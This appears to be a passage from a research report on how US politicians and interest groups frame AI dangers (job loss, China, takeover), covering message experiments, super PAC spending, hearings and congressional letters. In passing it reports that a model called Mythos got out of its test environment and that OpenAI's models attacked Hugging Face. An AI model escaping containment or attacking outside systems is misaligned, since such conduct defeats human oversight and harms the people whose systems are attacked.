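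A drawback of ranking is that it forces a trade-off between worries, even if people don't make one in real life. *Paper summary: the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes research in which Americans and Dutch people ranked possible causes of human extinction before and after seeing a news item or video about AI. If AI moved up the list, another cause had to move down, whether or not the participant had become less worried about it.

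The Zurich participants also read the extinction headlines in addition to their usual news, not in place of stories about biased software. A real newspaper that prints five articles about extinction may drop five others, and readers can't be worried by stories they never see. The experiments could therefore show only how extinction stories affect the people who read them.

Five headlines also could not reproduce the effect of a year's coverage. By February 2024, participants in every group had been exposed to extinction warnings for months. If those warnings had already made people less worried about bias, they would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

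The experiments also test only indirectly how the job-loss, China and takeover frames compete. Hoes and Gilardi grouped job loss with bias and misinformation as immediate harms, and their article has no results for competition with China. They report how extinction headlines affect other worries, but do not analyse whether headlines about immediate harms reduce worry about extinction.

### Experiments with articles and campaign messages

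Longer texts have larger effects than headlines. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI, either alone or with a mock news article of just over 400 words about either its benefits or its risks. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.8 points, twice as much as the article about benefits raised them. The article about risks also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21.

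In this experiment, people who read about the risks of AI also trusted science slightly less, and they agreed more strongly that scientists should understand future problems before releasing AI applications. These results are hard to compare with those from Zurich because the article covered errors, robots, surveillance and education together. The researchers also removed people who spent under 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

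Unlike the two experiments above, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find out which danger would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

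Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. None of the themes was competition with China.

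The result for existential risk depends on just three messages, and one message can strongly affect a theme's average. In the same paper, a single poor message about an AI therapist accounted for the negative average of the mental health theme. The method also measures only relative appeal. Someone who finds all 18 messages compelling still has to pick one in each set of four as the least compelling, so a low score doesn't mean a message has no effect.

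Staff of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper, and their acknowledgements do not name a funder. They believe AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to fail. But they also argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms, and the test supports that strategy.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why talk of extinction has not built a popular movement. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The researchers admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The Zurich results count somewhat against the first explanation, since people who read about extinction became more worried about it instead of dismissing it, though they may still have been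 unwilling to act.

The paper also appeared before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. People close to a Senate bill said his resignation motivated the bill. A warning can therefore affect politicians without a mass movement, which is less likely to form if the paper is right.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using anger about everyday harm, rather than direct warnings, to win rules that also protect against catastrophe. A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and liability for developers, and regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. But they warn that such campaigns might achieve only age limits or parental controls. This is a version of the complaint about jobs and China, because a government that has passed a popular but shallow measure may feel it has done enough about AI.

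### Worries, news space and legislative time

One danger can crowd out another in a person's mind, in the news or in a legislature, and evidence about one of these settings is weak evidence about the others.

The evidence is best on individual people's worries, and it suggests that worries about different AI harms can grow together. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control as wanted it to protect workers. Competition is more likely when people have to choose what to act on. The message test suggests that they would then usually choose jobs over extinction, so campaigners against takeover may have more reason to fear crowding out than people who argue that talk of takeover distracts from other harms.

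News outlets have limited space, but AI's share of it can grow, as it did after ChatGPT's release. If stories about AI causing human extinction displaced other coverage in 2023, much of that coverage was probably about subjects other than AI.

Stories about the same subject can still compete for attention. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, researchers examined four months of Twitter posts, blogs and online news. They found that attention to the government and attention to the ferry's owner displaced each other, whatever the outlet's political leaning. Reporters covering the attack on Hugging Face had a similar choice between blaming OpenAI's weak safeguards and describing a machine beyond human control. Averages over months or years would hide such competition, but daily counts of stories before and after Coxon's resignation would show whether coverage of AI takeover displaced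 coverage of job loss that week.

**Legislative time.** Committee time is the scarcest of the three and has the weakest evidence. DeGolia (2014) argues that Congress treats public concerns unevenly because its attention is limited. The study considers both crowding out and spillover, in which attention to one issue helps another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the Zurich result for individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

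The House China committee's hearing in June 2025 is a small example of both effects. Members also raised job loss and loss of control over AI, but had little time for answers. Some legislators deliberately combine these warnings.

Different committees of Congress have also often handled the three dangers. Because committees can work at the same time, their members compete less for hearings than for votes in the full chamber and places in large bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence act. Monthly counts of hearings on each danger could reveal crowding out if hearings on jobs fell whenever hearings on takeover rose. If both rose together, spillover would be the better explanation.

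## Who promotes each account of the danger

Companies, universities and campaign groups suggest witnesses for congressional hearings on AI. Witnesses often bring an account of the danger as well as expertise, as Mark Beall did when he told the House China committee about two races.

Organised groups also supply numbers, draft bills, advertising and campaign money. Numbers such as the estimate by Senator Sanders's staff of nearly 100 million lost jobs are easy to produce and repeat. A bill takes longer to write, but a legislator with one ready can introduce it as soon as the danger is in the news. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a safety bill by Scott Wiener, a California state senator. The governor vetoed it, but Wiener won a seat in Congress two years later.

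| Frame | Main promoters | What they supply | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Unions, progressive groups such as Working Families Power, Sanders and his staff, some AI executives | Job estimates, polls, workers' own stories | Members, bargaining power, votes |
| China | AI companies and investors who oppose state rules, defence and China specialists | Testimony, comparisons of the two countries, proposals for chip controls | Lighter regulation, defence contracts, research money |
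| Takeover | The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI, some AI researchers and executives | Open letters, probabilities of catastrophe, safety bills | Donations, influence, rules that may burden competitors |

Unions have mostly fought over AI one occupation at a time. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI in scriptwriting after its 2023 strike, and the Teamsters have lobbied for state laws requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks.

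AI safety groups depend on a few very rich donors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded both the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that studies competition with China.

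Some of the people who warn about competition with China work or have worked in the technology industry. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the national commission that warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has promoted all three accounts, warning of mass unemployment, a Chinese lead and AI going badly wrong.

### Six Senate hearings

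*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes and looked for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

Ten of the witnesses came from the technology industry. The paper gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share was either 48 or 63 percent. The ten seem to include two professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach lists under both academia and industry. Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he was not a typical industry witness. Media companies and their trade associations had three witnesses at a hearing on journalism, but nobody testified for a union.

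Leach found three shared assumptions:

- **AI will bring tremendous benefits.** Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped that AI would help cure cancer, but said that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.
- **AI is inevitable.** Blumenthal compared its development to a gold rush and doubted that a pause would happen, though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.
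- **American AI serves American values.** Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation. Leach calls this assumption "AI nationalism".

Together, the second and third assumptions make the China frame hard to resist, because if AI is coming whatever Congress does, the only question left is which country builds it.

Leach argues that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators took them up, but in some of her own examples the senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and Nvidia's William Dally used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons raised the danger of AI built on Chinese Communist values at the first hearing, while Gupta's warning came at the fifth. Leach also doesn't count how often senators challenged the industry. Her study is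 weak evidence of who persuaded whom, though it is good evidence of what people in the room assumed.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on official filings, venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $50 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

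Two former members of the House lead Public First, which supports stricter rules. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei and about $2.2 million from five other Anthropic employees, including Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Official filings show much less campaign spending than the networks' totals in the press. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future:

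| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign spending in federal filings | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by 22 October |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores in Manhattan | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

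Late spending may explain part of the gap. Spending on races for state office probably explains another part, since federal filings on congressional races leave it out. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

Pledges are also easy to mistake for money received. Leading the Future (2026) declared $50.3 million in its official report for 2025, but in April Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the group had raised more than $125 million that year.

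By 14 October 2026, its main committee had received $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Of the money paid out, $47 million went to other committees, so adding it to those committees' advertising spending would count the same money twice.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the parent nonprofit of Public First, and many newspapers reported the first $20 million as election money. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred its use in federal elections. Neither organisation had disclosed this until Transformer asked.

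The gift could still help with elections indirectly. A nonprofit of this kind may not make electioneering its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that less than half of its spending can go to elections. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections. Transformer calculated in the spring, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from donors whose names the nonprofit keeps secret.

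### The Manhattan primary

Alex Bores wrote New York's AI safety law as a state legislator and ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. Leading the Future made him its first big target, and Public First defended him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, or 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries. In June he lost the Democratic nomination to Micah Lasher, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

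By the official figures, Public First spent $5 million more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him, yet the race became known as Leading the Future's biggest success. Either the attacks were much more effective than the support, or AI money didn't decide the race. One primary isn't enough to tell which, because nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

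The victory also had drawbacks for the group. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Bores told Sledge that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". Few House primary candidates get so much national attention, so the campaign to punish him for advocating regulation may have made his cause better known.

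### What the advertisements talked about

Most of the advertisements had little to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes one that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies, and another that repeated Donald Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reports that both networks focused on subjects such as immigration, Trump and health care.

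| Network | What its advertisements talked about | What its donors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Mostly immigration, Trump and health care | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Public First | Mostly the same, with some on children's safety online and chip exports to China | Stricter safety and transparency rules for AI companies |

This makes sense if the donors want a legislator's goodwill. A grateful member of Congress can vote for the donor's AI policy even if her voters chose her for her position on health care. Advertisements like these do almost nothing to draw voters' attention to AI, and their content alone does not reveal why the donors paid for them.

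Public First did mention AI in some campaigns, but it chose more popular dangers than takeover. In February it announced advertisements praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips from China, according to Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Donors who fear a takeover were therefore helping to pay for messages about the danger from China. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, paid social media influencers to spread its message without disclosing it, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). This is a press release from an opponent, The Tech Oversight Project, and it cites reporting in *WIRED*.

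### Whether the money changed results

A group can raise its success rate by choosing easy races, so Leading the Future's record of 41 winners out of 48 is not necessarily better than Public First's 10 out of 17. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

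Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest late spending supported Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future's network spent $5.2 million on her, by Citation Needed's count.

In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent about $1.6 million to get the Republican Scott Singer nominated, including on attacks against a rival. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future spent over $300,000 in the primaries on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of AI money, because voters across the country turned against Republicans out of anger about living costs and the war in Iran.

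Outside money is more likely to sway a primary than a general election, since fewer people vote and party loyalty can't decide the result. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her primary after Public First spent $1.6 million on her, and she might have lost without that money.

Backing a winning candidate also doesn't guarantee donors the policy they want. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails because AI "could also destroy our kids". Donors may get more from threatening to spend than from spending. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argues that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI regulation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If the threat worked,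 legislators decided not to introduce some bills, and election results wouldn't show that. But legislators may now fear voters more, especially after polls in which many people said AI money would put them off a candidate.

Lobbying is less visible than campaign spending and continues between elections. Eleven large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year, more than the campaign spending that both super PAC networks reported in federal filings, though the companies also lobby on subjects other than AI.

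### Do takeover warnings serve the companies that issue them?

Some critics who dismiss the warnings as publicity also suspect that AI companies want rules their competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth nearly $1 trillion by September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), so either could pay for safety audits that would ruin a start-up. Anthropic could also benefit from its reputation for caution if customers came to care more about safety.

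Campaign donations don't fit this theory well. If strict rules protected the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to give $25 million to a group that opposes such rules. The laws Anthropic has supported in New York and California also apply mainly to the largest developers, including Anthropic itself. Some of Public First's donors have no obvious commercial interest, such as Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

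The motives of Anthropic's employees are harder to judge because many own shares in the company. A gift of nearly $1 million from one of them could come from fear of an AI takeover, hope of a higher share price, or both. Anthropic's silence about the limits on its donation also makes its own motives harder to trust because, as Transformer points out, Public First looked more formidable while everyone believed that Anthropic was paying for its campaigns.

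### Does the China argument serve opponents of regulation?

Birnbaum reports that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied against state safety rules, partly on the grounds that the rules could endanger the American lead over China. The argument is convenient for them because it presents a company's wish to avoid costs as a matter of national security. They can also use it against almost any rule, since every rule takes some time or money to follow.

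However, some people who warn about competition with China would gain nothing from weaker regulation, and some want more regulation. Amodei fears a Chinese lead and supports safety laws. Most members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for limits on chip exports that would reduce Nvidia's sales. A lobbyist's motive for citing China also doesn't affect how long a particular safety test would delay American developers, which legislators need to know before they vote.

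### How to tell belief from interest

The most useful evidence of sincerity is whether people act on their stated fears when doing so is against their own interests. An executive who fears an AI takeover should support rules that bind his own company, and should slow down when tests go badly even if competitors don't. An investor who fears China should support chip controls even when they reduce the value of his own holdings. His opposition to a state safety law doesn't show whether he is sincere, because blocking the law would save his companies money, and he would have that reason to oppose it even if he didn't care about China.

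Altman wrote publicly about the danger of superhuman AI in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, so he didn't invent the worry to sell its products. This is weaker evidence about his motives now, since a person can keep repeating an old belief because it has become useful. Better evidence would come from whether executives change their position on regulation when their company falls behind, or when a proposed rule begins to cost more than they expected.

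Private documents, such as emails and board minutes, could provide the best evidence of whether executives who warn Congress about AI takeover or China give the same warnings when they decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Tobacco companies' internal papers showed that executives knew much more about the harm of smoking than they admitted in public. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and Senator Ed Markey has promised to send technology companies a large number of subpoenas, according to Miller and colleagues.

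## What legislators say about AI

Most legislators say very little about AI, although lobbyists and campaigners compete to influence what they say. Fewer than 2% of speeches in national parliaments mention AI.

Speeches are a fair measure of AI's salience to legislators, because a member who talks about AI in a debate gives up time she could have spent on another issue. Adding a paragraph about AI to a campaign website doesn't require cutting another, and signing a colleague's letter takes a few minutes, so websites and letters are more like answers to a direct poll question about AI.

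### Speeches in 33 parliaments

The best evidence on speeches comes from Chueri and Törnberg, who collected 1,514,950 from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used debates of the full lower house, or of the single house where a parliament has only one, and left out procedural remarks. The US data therefore come from floor debates in the House of Representatives and exclude senators and committee hearings.

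Chueri and Törnberg studied how politicians connect AI with work. They searched for keywords in many languages and found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI or automation. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to analyze each speech in its original language and identify those that linked AI to jobs, wages, skills or working conditions, of which there were 5,317. They also used the model to record whether the speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done.

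The model agreed with a human coder about the relevance of 97.8 percent of 538 speeches. Its F1 scores were 0.89 for threats and opportunities and 0.88 for remedies. When a second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent. These checks do not show how many speeches the keyword search missed. Chueri and Törnberg withheld each speaker's party from the model, but a speech can easily reveal the party, which may have influenced some of the coding.

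Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of speeches that the keyword search found rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent, or one in 175. The other 14,094 speeches from the keyword search had no clear connection with work. Any speeches about AI takeover or military rivalry with China are probably among them, but the study did not sort them by the danger they discussed.

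Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1 percent of what speakers said about threats to work, followed by control of workers by software (19.5 percent), falling behind in the AI economy (14.8 percent) and gaps in skills (12.5 percent). People who fear falling behind want more AI, so about a seventh of this content supports faster adoption. These subtopics are less reliable than the broad categories, because a computer grouped short summaries of the speeches and the researchers named the groups afterwards.

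Although speakers worried about incomes, only 2.3 percent of their proposals were for compensation, such as unemployment benefits, basic income and shorter working hours. Investment in AI and help with adopting it made up 55.2 percent, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. The largest group of regulation proposals (36.1 percent) concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative industries rather than jobs in general. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2 percent of the regulation proposals, or about 6 percent of all proposals.

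Talk of compensation may be rare because few people have yet lost jobs to AI in a way that politicians can see. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who lose out do not yet form a large and stable enough group for parties to compete over. If so, talk of compensation should increase after visible layoffs, which could be checked in speeches from 2027 or 2028.

### Left, right and government

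Party families differed little in how often they talked about AI and work, but a great deal in how they described it:

| Party family | Description of AI at work | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment |
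| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, threat in about a third | Investment |

The percentages are shares of the speeches that took a clear view, and one speech can describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity. Speakers who called AI a threat mostly wanted regulation, while those who called it an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. The policy preference may have come first, since a politician who already dislikes regulation has a good reason to talk about AI's benefits.

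The radical right's speeches about AI sounded much like those of mainstream conservatives. The radical right might have been expected to campaign on job loss, because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Chueri and Törnberg argue that parties fit a new technology into arguments they already make. Radical-right politicians often talk about national strength, which fits easily with warnings about falling behind other countries, but they have less practice arguing for workers' rights over the software that manages them.

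Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, even after accounting for party family, country and year. Ministers have to answer for economic growth and probably have a national AI strategy to defend, while opposition members can point out the dangers without having to solve them. But the study compares different parties, so it does not show that taking office changes what a party says.

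American speeches leaned strongly towards opportunity, as did those in Canada, Taiwan and Germany. Polls find that most Americans are more worried than excited about AI, so members of the House sounded more optimistic than their voters. The speeches studied end in April 2026, before the summer's incidents and most of the election campaign. Chueri and Törnberg warn against drawing strong conclusions from national rankings, because parliaments debate and keep records differently.

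### Asking a chatbot about every member of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026, describes an attempt to find out what every member of Congress had said about AI. The author had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much the member worried about human extinction, and how far competition with China motivated the member's views. The parliamentary study covers neither extinction nor competition with China. The survey cost about $300.

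Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously, and the author lists 21 names. They comprise ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The author accordingly saw no partisan split in awareness of AGI. But sorting the 21 by the author's own comments on them shows a clear split over what follows from it:

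| Members who take AGI seriously | Concerned about safety, at least tentatively | Mainly or only concerned about losing a race |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Sanders | 10 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 6 |

Members of Congress who are persuaded that AGI is coming may therefore still not want to slow it down. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China in AI, all other risks would "seem tame by comparison". The Democrat in the last column is Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.

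Most members who talked about AI also mentioned China, regardless of party, and the most conservative were the most likely to talk only about China. Each member's score measures how exclusively they talked about China, from 0 if it played no part in their views on AI, to 50 if it was one motive among several, to 100 if it was the only motive. This scale exaggerates some members' focus on China. A member whose single recorded statement was about smuggled chips could score near 100, while one who had given ten speeches about China and ten about jobs would score about 50.

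The scoring method can also misrepresent GPT-4o's assessment. It averages the model's possible answers, weighted by their probability, instead of using the most likely one. If the model gives a 60 percent chance to a score of 90 and a 40 percent chance to a score of 30, the member gets a 66 and looks moderately worried, even though the possible scores indicate that she is either very worried or not very worried.

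Other weaknesses are more serious. The author checked many of the quotes and found few errors, but reports no systematic comparison with human coders, so the scores' error rate is unknown. The 151 members may have said nothing, or Claude may have missed their statements. A reader who works in politics commented on the post that members can voice concern about an issue and still vote against every bill on it. *What Washington Says About AGI* is useful as a list of names and quotations from the start of 2026, but its scores are too noisy to compare two particular members.

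A simpler measure would be how often members mention AI in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes such a count, but its data end in 2020, and a search found no comparable figures that reach 2026. The count included "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but not their abbreviations, so it would miss a speech that used only "AI". If members now use the abbreviation more, repeating the count today would understate how much attention has grown.

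A search also found no current count of the British parliamentarians who support a statement by the campaign group ControlAI. Such a count would show how many publicly endorse a concern, but not how often they raise it.

### Letters and hearings in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. On 13 May, 35 members of the House wrote to the National Cyber Director to ask for a plan to deal with the flaws (Office of Representative Latta (2026)). Only five of the 35 were on the January list of members who took AGI seriously. Members could worry about hackers without believing in AGI, so the letter is better evidence of wider interest in AI's dangers than of wider belief in superintelligence.

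The May signatories mostly wrote about software flaws, but they also wanted the government to monitor sudden jumps in AI's ability to help with weapons research or to do AI research. They expected China to try to steal the most capable models. They did not mention job loss, or that Mythos had got out of its test environment.

Some members also questioned how much the administration told the public. On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been ordered to stop publishing its tests of advanced models (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

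After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, members began to write about what AI systems do by themselves:

| Date | Members | Dangers they named | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May, letter | 19 Republicans, 16 Democrats | Hacking, weapons research, theft by China | A plan from the administration |
| 10 August, letter | 19 Democrats | Models that hack outsiders, mass unemployment | Public hearings with AI companies' chief executives |
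| 15 September, letter | 7 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Models that hack outsiders, damage to infrastructure and banks | Legislation |
| 19 November, new caucus | 26 members, including 7 Republicans | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control, threats to national security | Expert briefings and bipartisan bills |

Casar and the other August signatories wanted the executives to answer questions under oath. In their letter, they called the attacks a possible "canary in the coal mine" and used the executives' own predictions of unemployment against them. They did not mention China. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was the only member to sign both this letter and the one in May.

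By September, legislators were arguing over whether Congress should act at all. The ten signatories of that month's letter complained that the public depended on what companies chose to report, and warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot" (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). The letter was addressed to Speaker Mike Johnson, who had just told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). The House left for its pre-election recess the same week, a day early.

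The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed after the election, mentioned loss of control in its founding announcement. Its leaders cited the July attack as a reason for founding it, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. This is a clear change from May, when legislators who wrote about a model that had escaped from its test environment did not mention the escape.

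Republicans made up over half of the signatories in May but about a quarter of the new caucus. This may have more to do with what each group asked for than with the dangers it described. Supporting a plan to defend software against hackers and China didn't commit anyone to regulating American companies, whereas the September signatories wanted laws that President Trump had said were unnecessary. But whoever drafts a letter chooses whom to ask for a signature, and four small groups are not enough evidence that Republicans as a whole lost interest.

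### What candidates put on their websites

In August 2026 the *Washington Post* analysed the websites of 1,200 candidates for Congress and governor who were still running on the 10th. Hundreds of them had a position on AI or data centres, and nearly 40 percent of races had at least one such candidate, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report on the analysis, *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見 關注度勝以色列、種族主義*. More candidates mentioned AI than Israel, manufacturing or racism.

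The share of races in which AI comes up is higher than the share of candidates who mention it, because a race counts if just one candidate's website mentions AI. If every race had two candidates who decided independently whether to mention AI, 40 percent of races would correspond to about 23 percent of candidates. That would still be a lot for an issue that few candidates had discussed two years earlier. Data centres were the most common AI subject, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

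Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About* gives the analysis by party:

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Broad harms from AI | 90% | 10% |
| Data centres | 84% | 16% |
| Use by police and the military | 77% | 23% |
| Children's safety | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Broad benefits of AI | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

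These figures probably show the party make-up of the candidates who raised each subject, which would mean that 72 percent of the candidates who wrote about AI and jobs were Democrats. Gizmodo presents them as the share of each party's candidates writing about AI who raised each subject, but that is probably a mistake, because every row adds up to exactly 100 percent.

The difference matters because Democrats seem to have written more about AI in general, and were even the majority of candidates who praised its benefits. If 70 percent of candidates with an AI position were Democrats, then among those candidates the parties would have been almost equally likely to mention jobs, but Republicans would have been about seven times as likely as Democrats to mention China. China would then have divided the parties much more than job loss did, which agrees with the January survey. The published accounts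 do not give the Democrats' actual share of candidates with an AI position, so the factor of seven is only an illustration.

The listed subjects do not include AI takeover. Candidates who feared it probably fall under "broad harms", along with others who disliked AI for different reasons. The websites also show what candidates wanted voters to read in August, a month before Jacob Coxon resigned.

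### Why members choose one danger over another

**Constituents.** Voters seem to have had the most visible influence on what politicians said about data centres. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for the House in Michigan, had not planned to campaign on data centres but did so because voters kept raising them, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Politicians like to say that they are following their voters, so a change of position is better evidence of voters' influence than a politician's own explanation. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, generally supported data centres until his Republican opponent attacked him for it, and then restricted them (Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*).

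Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey also changed his position. A primary challenger had accused him of doing nothing about electricity bills. Pallone won the primary in June and a few weeks later backed a national ban on data centres against his party leaders' wishes, according to World Journal. The campaign may have shown him how strongly his voters felt. Superintelligence has caused no comparable local dispute, which may be why AI takeover appears more often in letters to officials than in campaign material.

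A committee can usually hold hearings only on subjects within its jurisdiction, so its members learn to describe AI in those terms. On 24 February 2026, a House education subcommittee held a hearing on teaching in the age of AI, while a science subcommittee discussed electricity for data centres. The House China committee discussed loss of control of AI as part of the rivalry with China. Later in the autumn, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote jointly to the White House. They asked for a plan covering both AI safety and hacking, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

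Members of Congress ask for committee seats that match their interests, so committee assignments are weaker evidence than they seem that committees influence what members say about AI. A better test will come in January 2027, when the new Congress begins and many members change committees. If jurisdiction matters, a member who moves from a committee on labour to one on defence should talk less about jobs and more about China.

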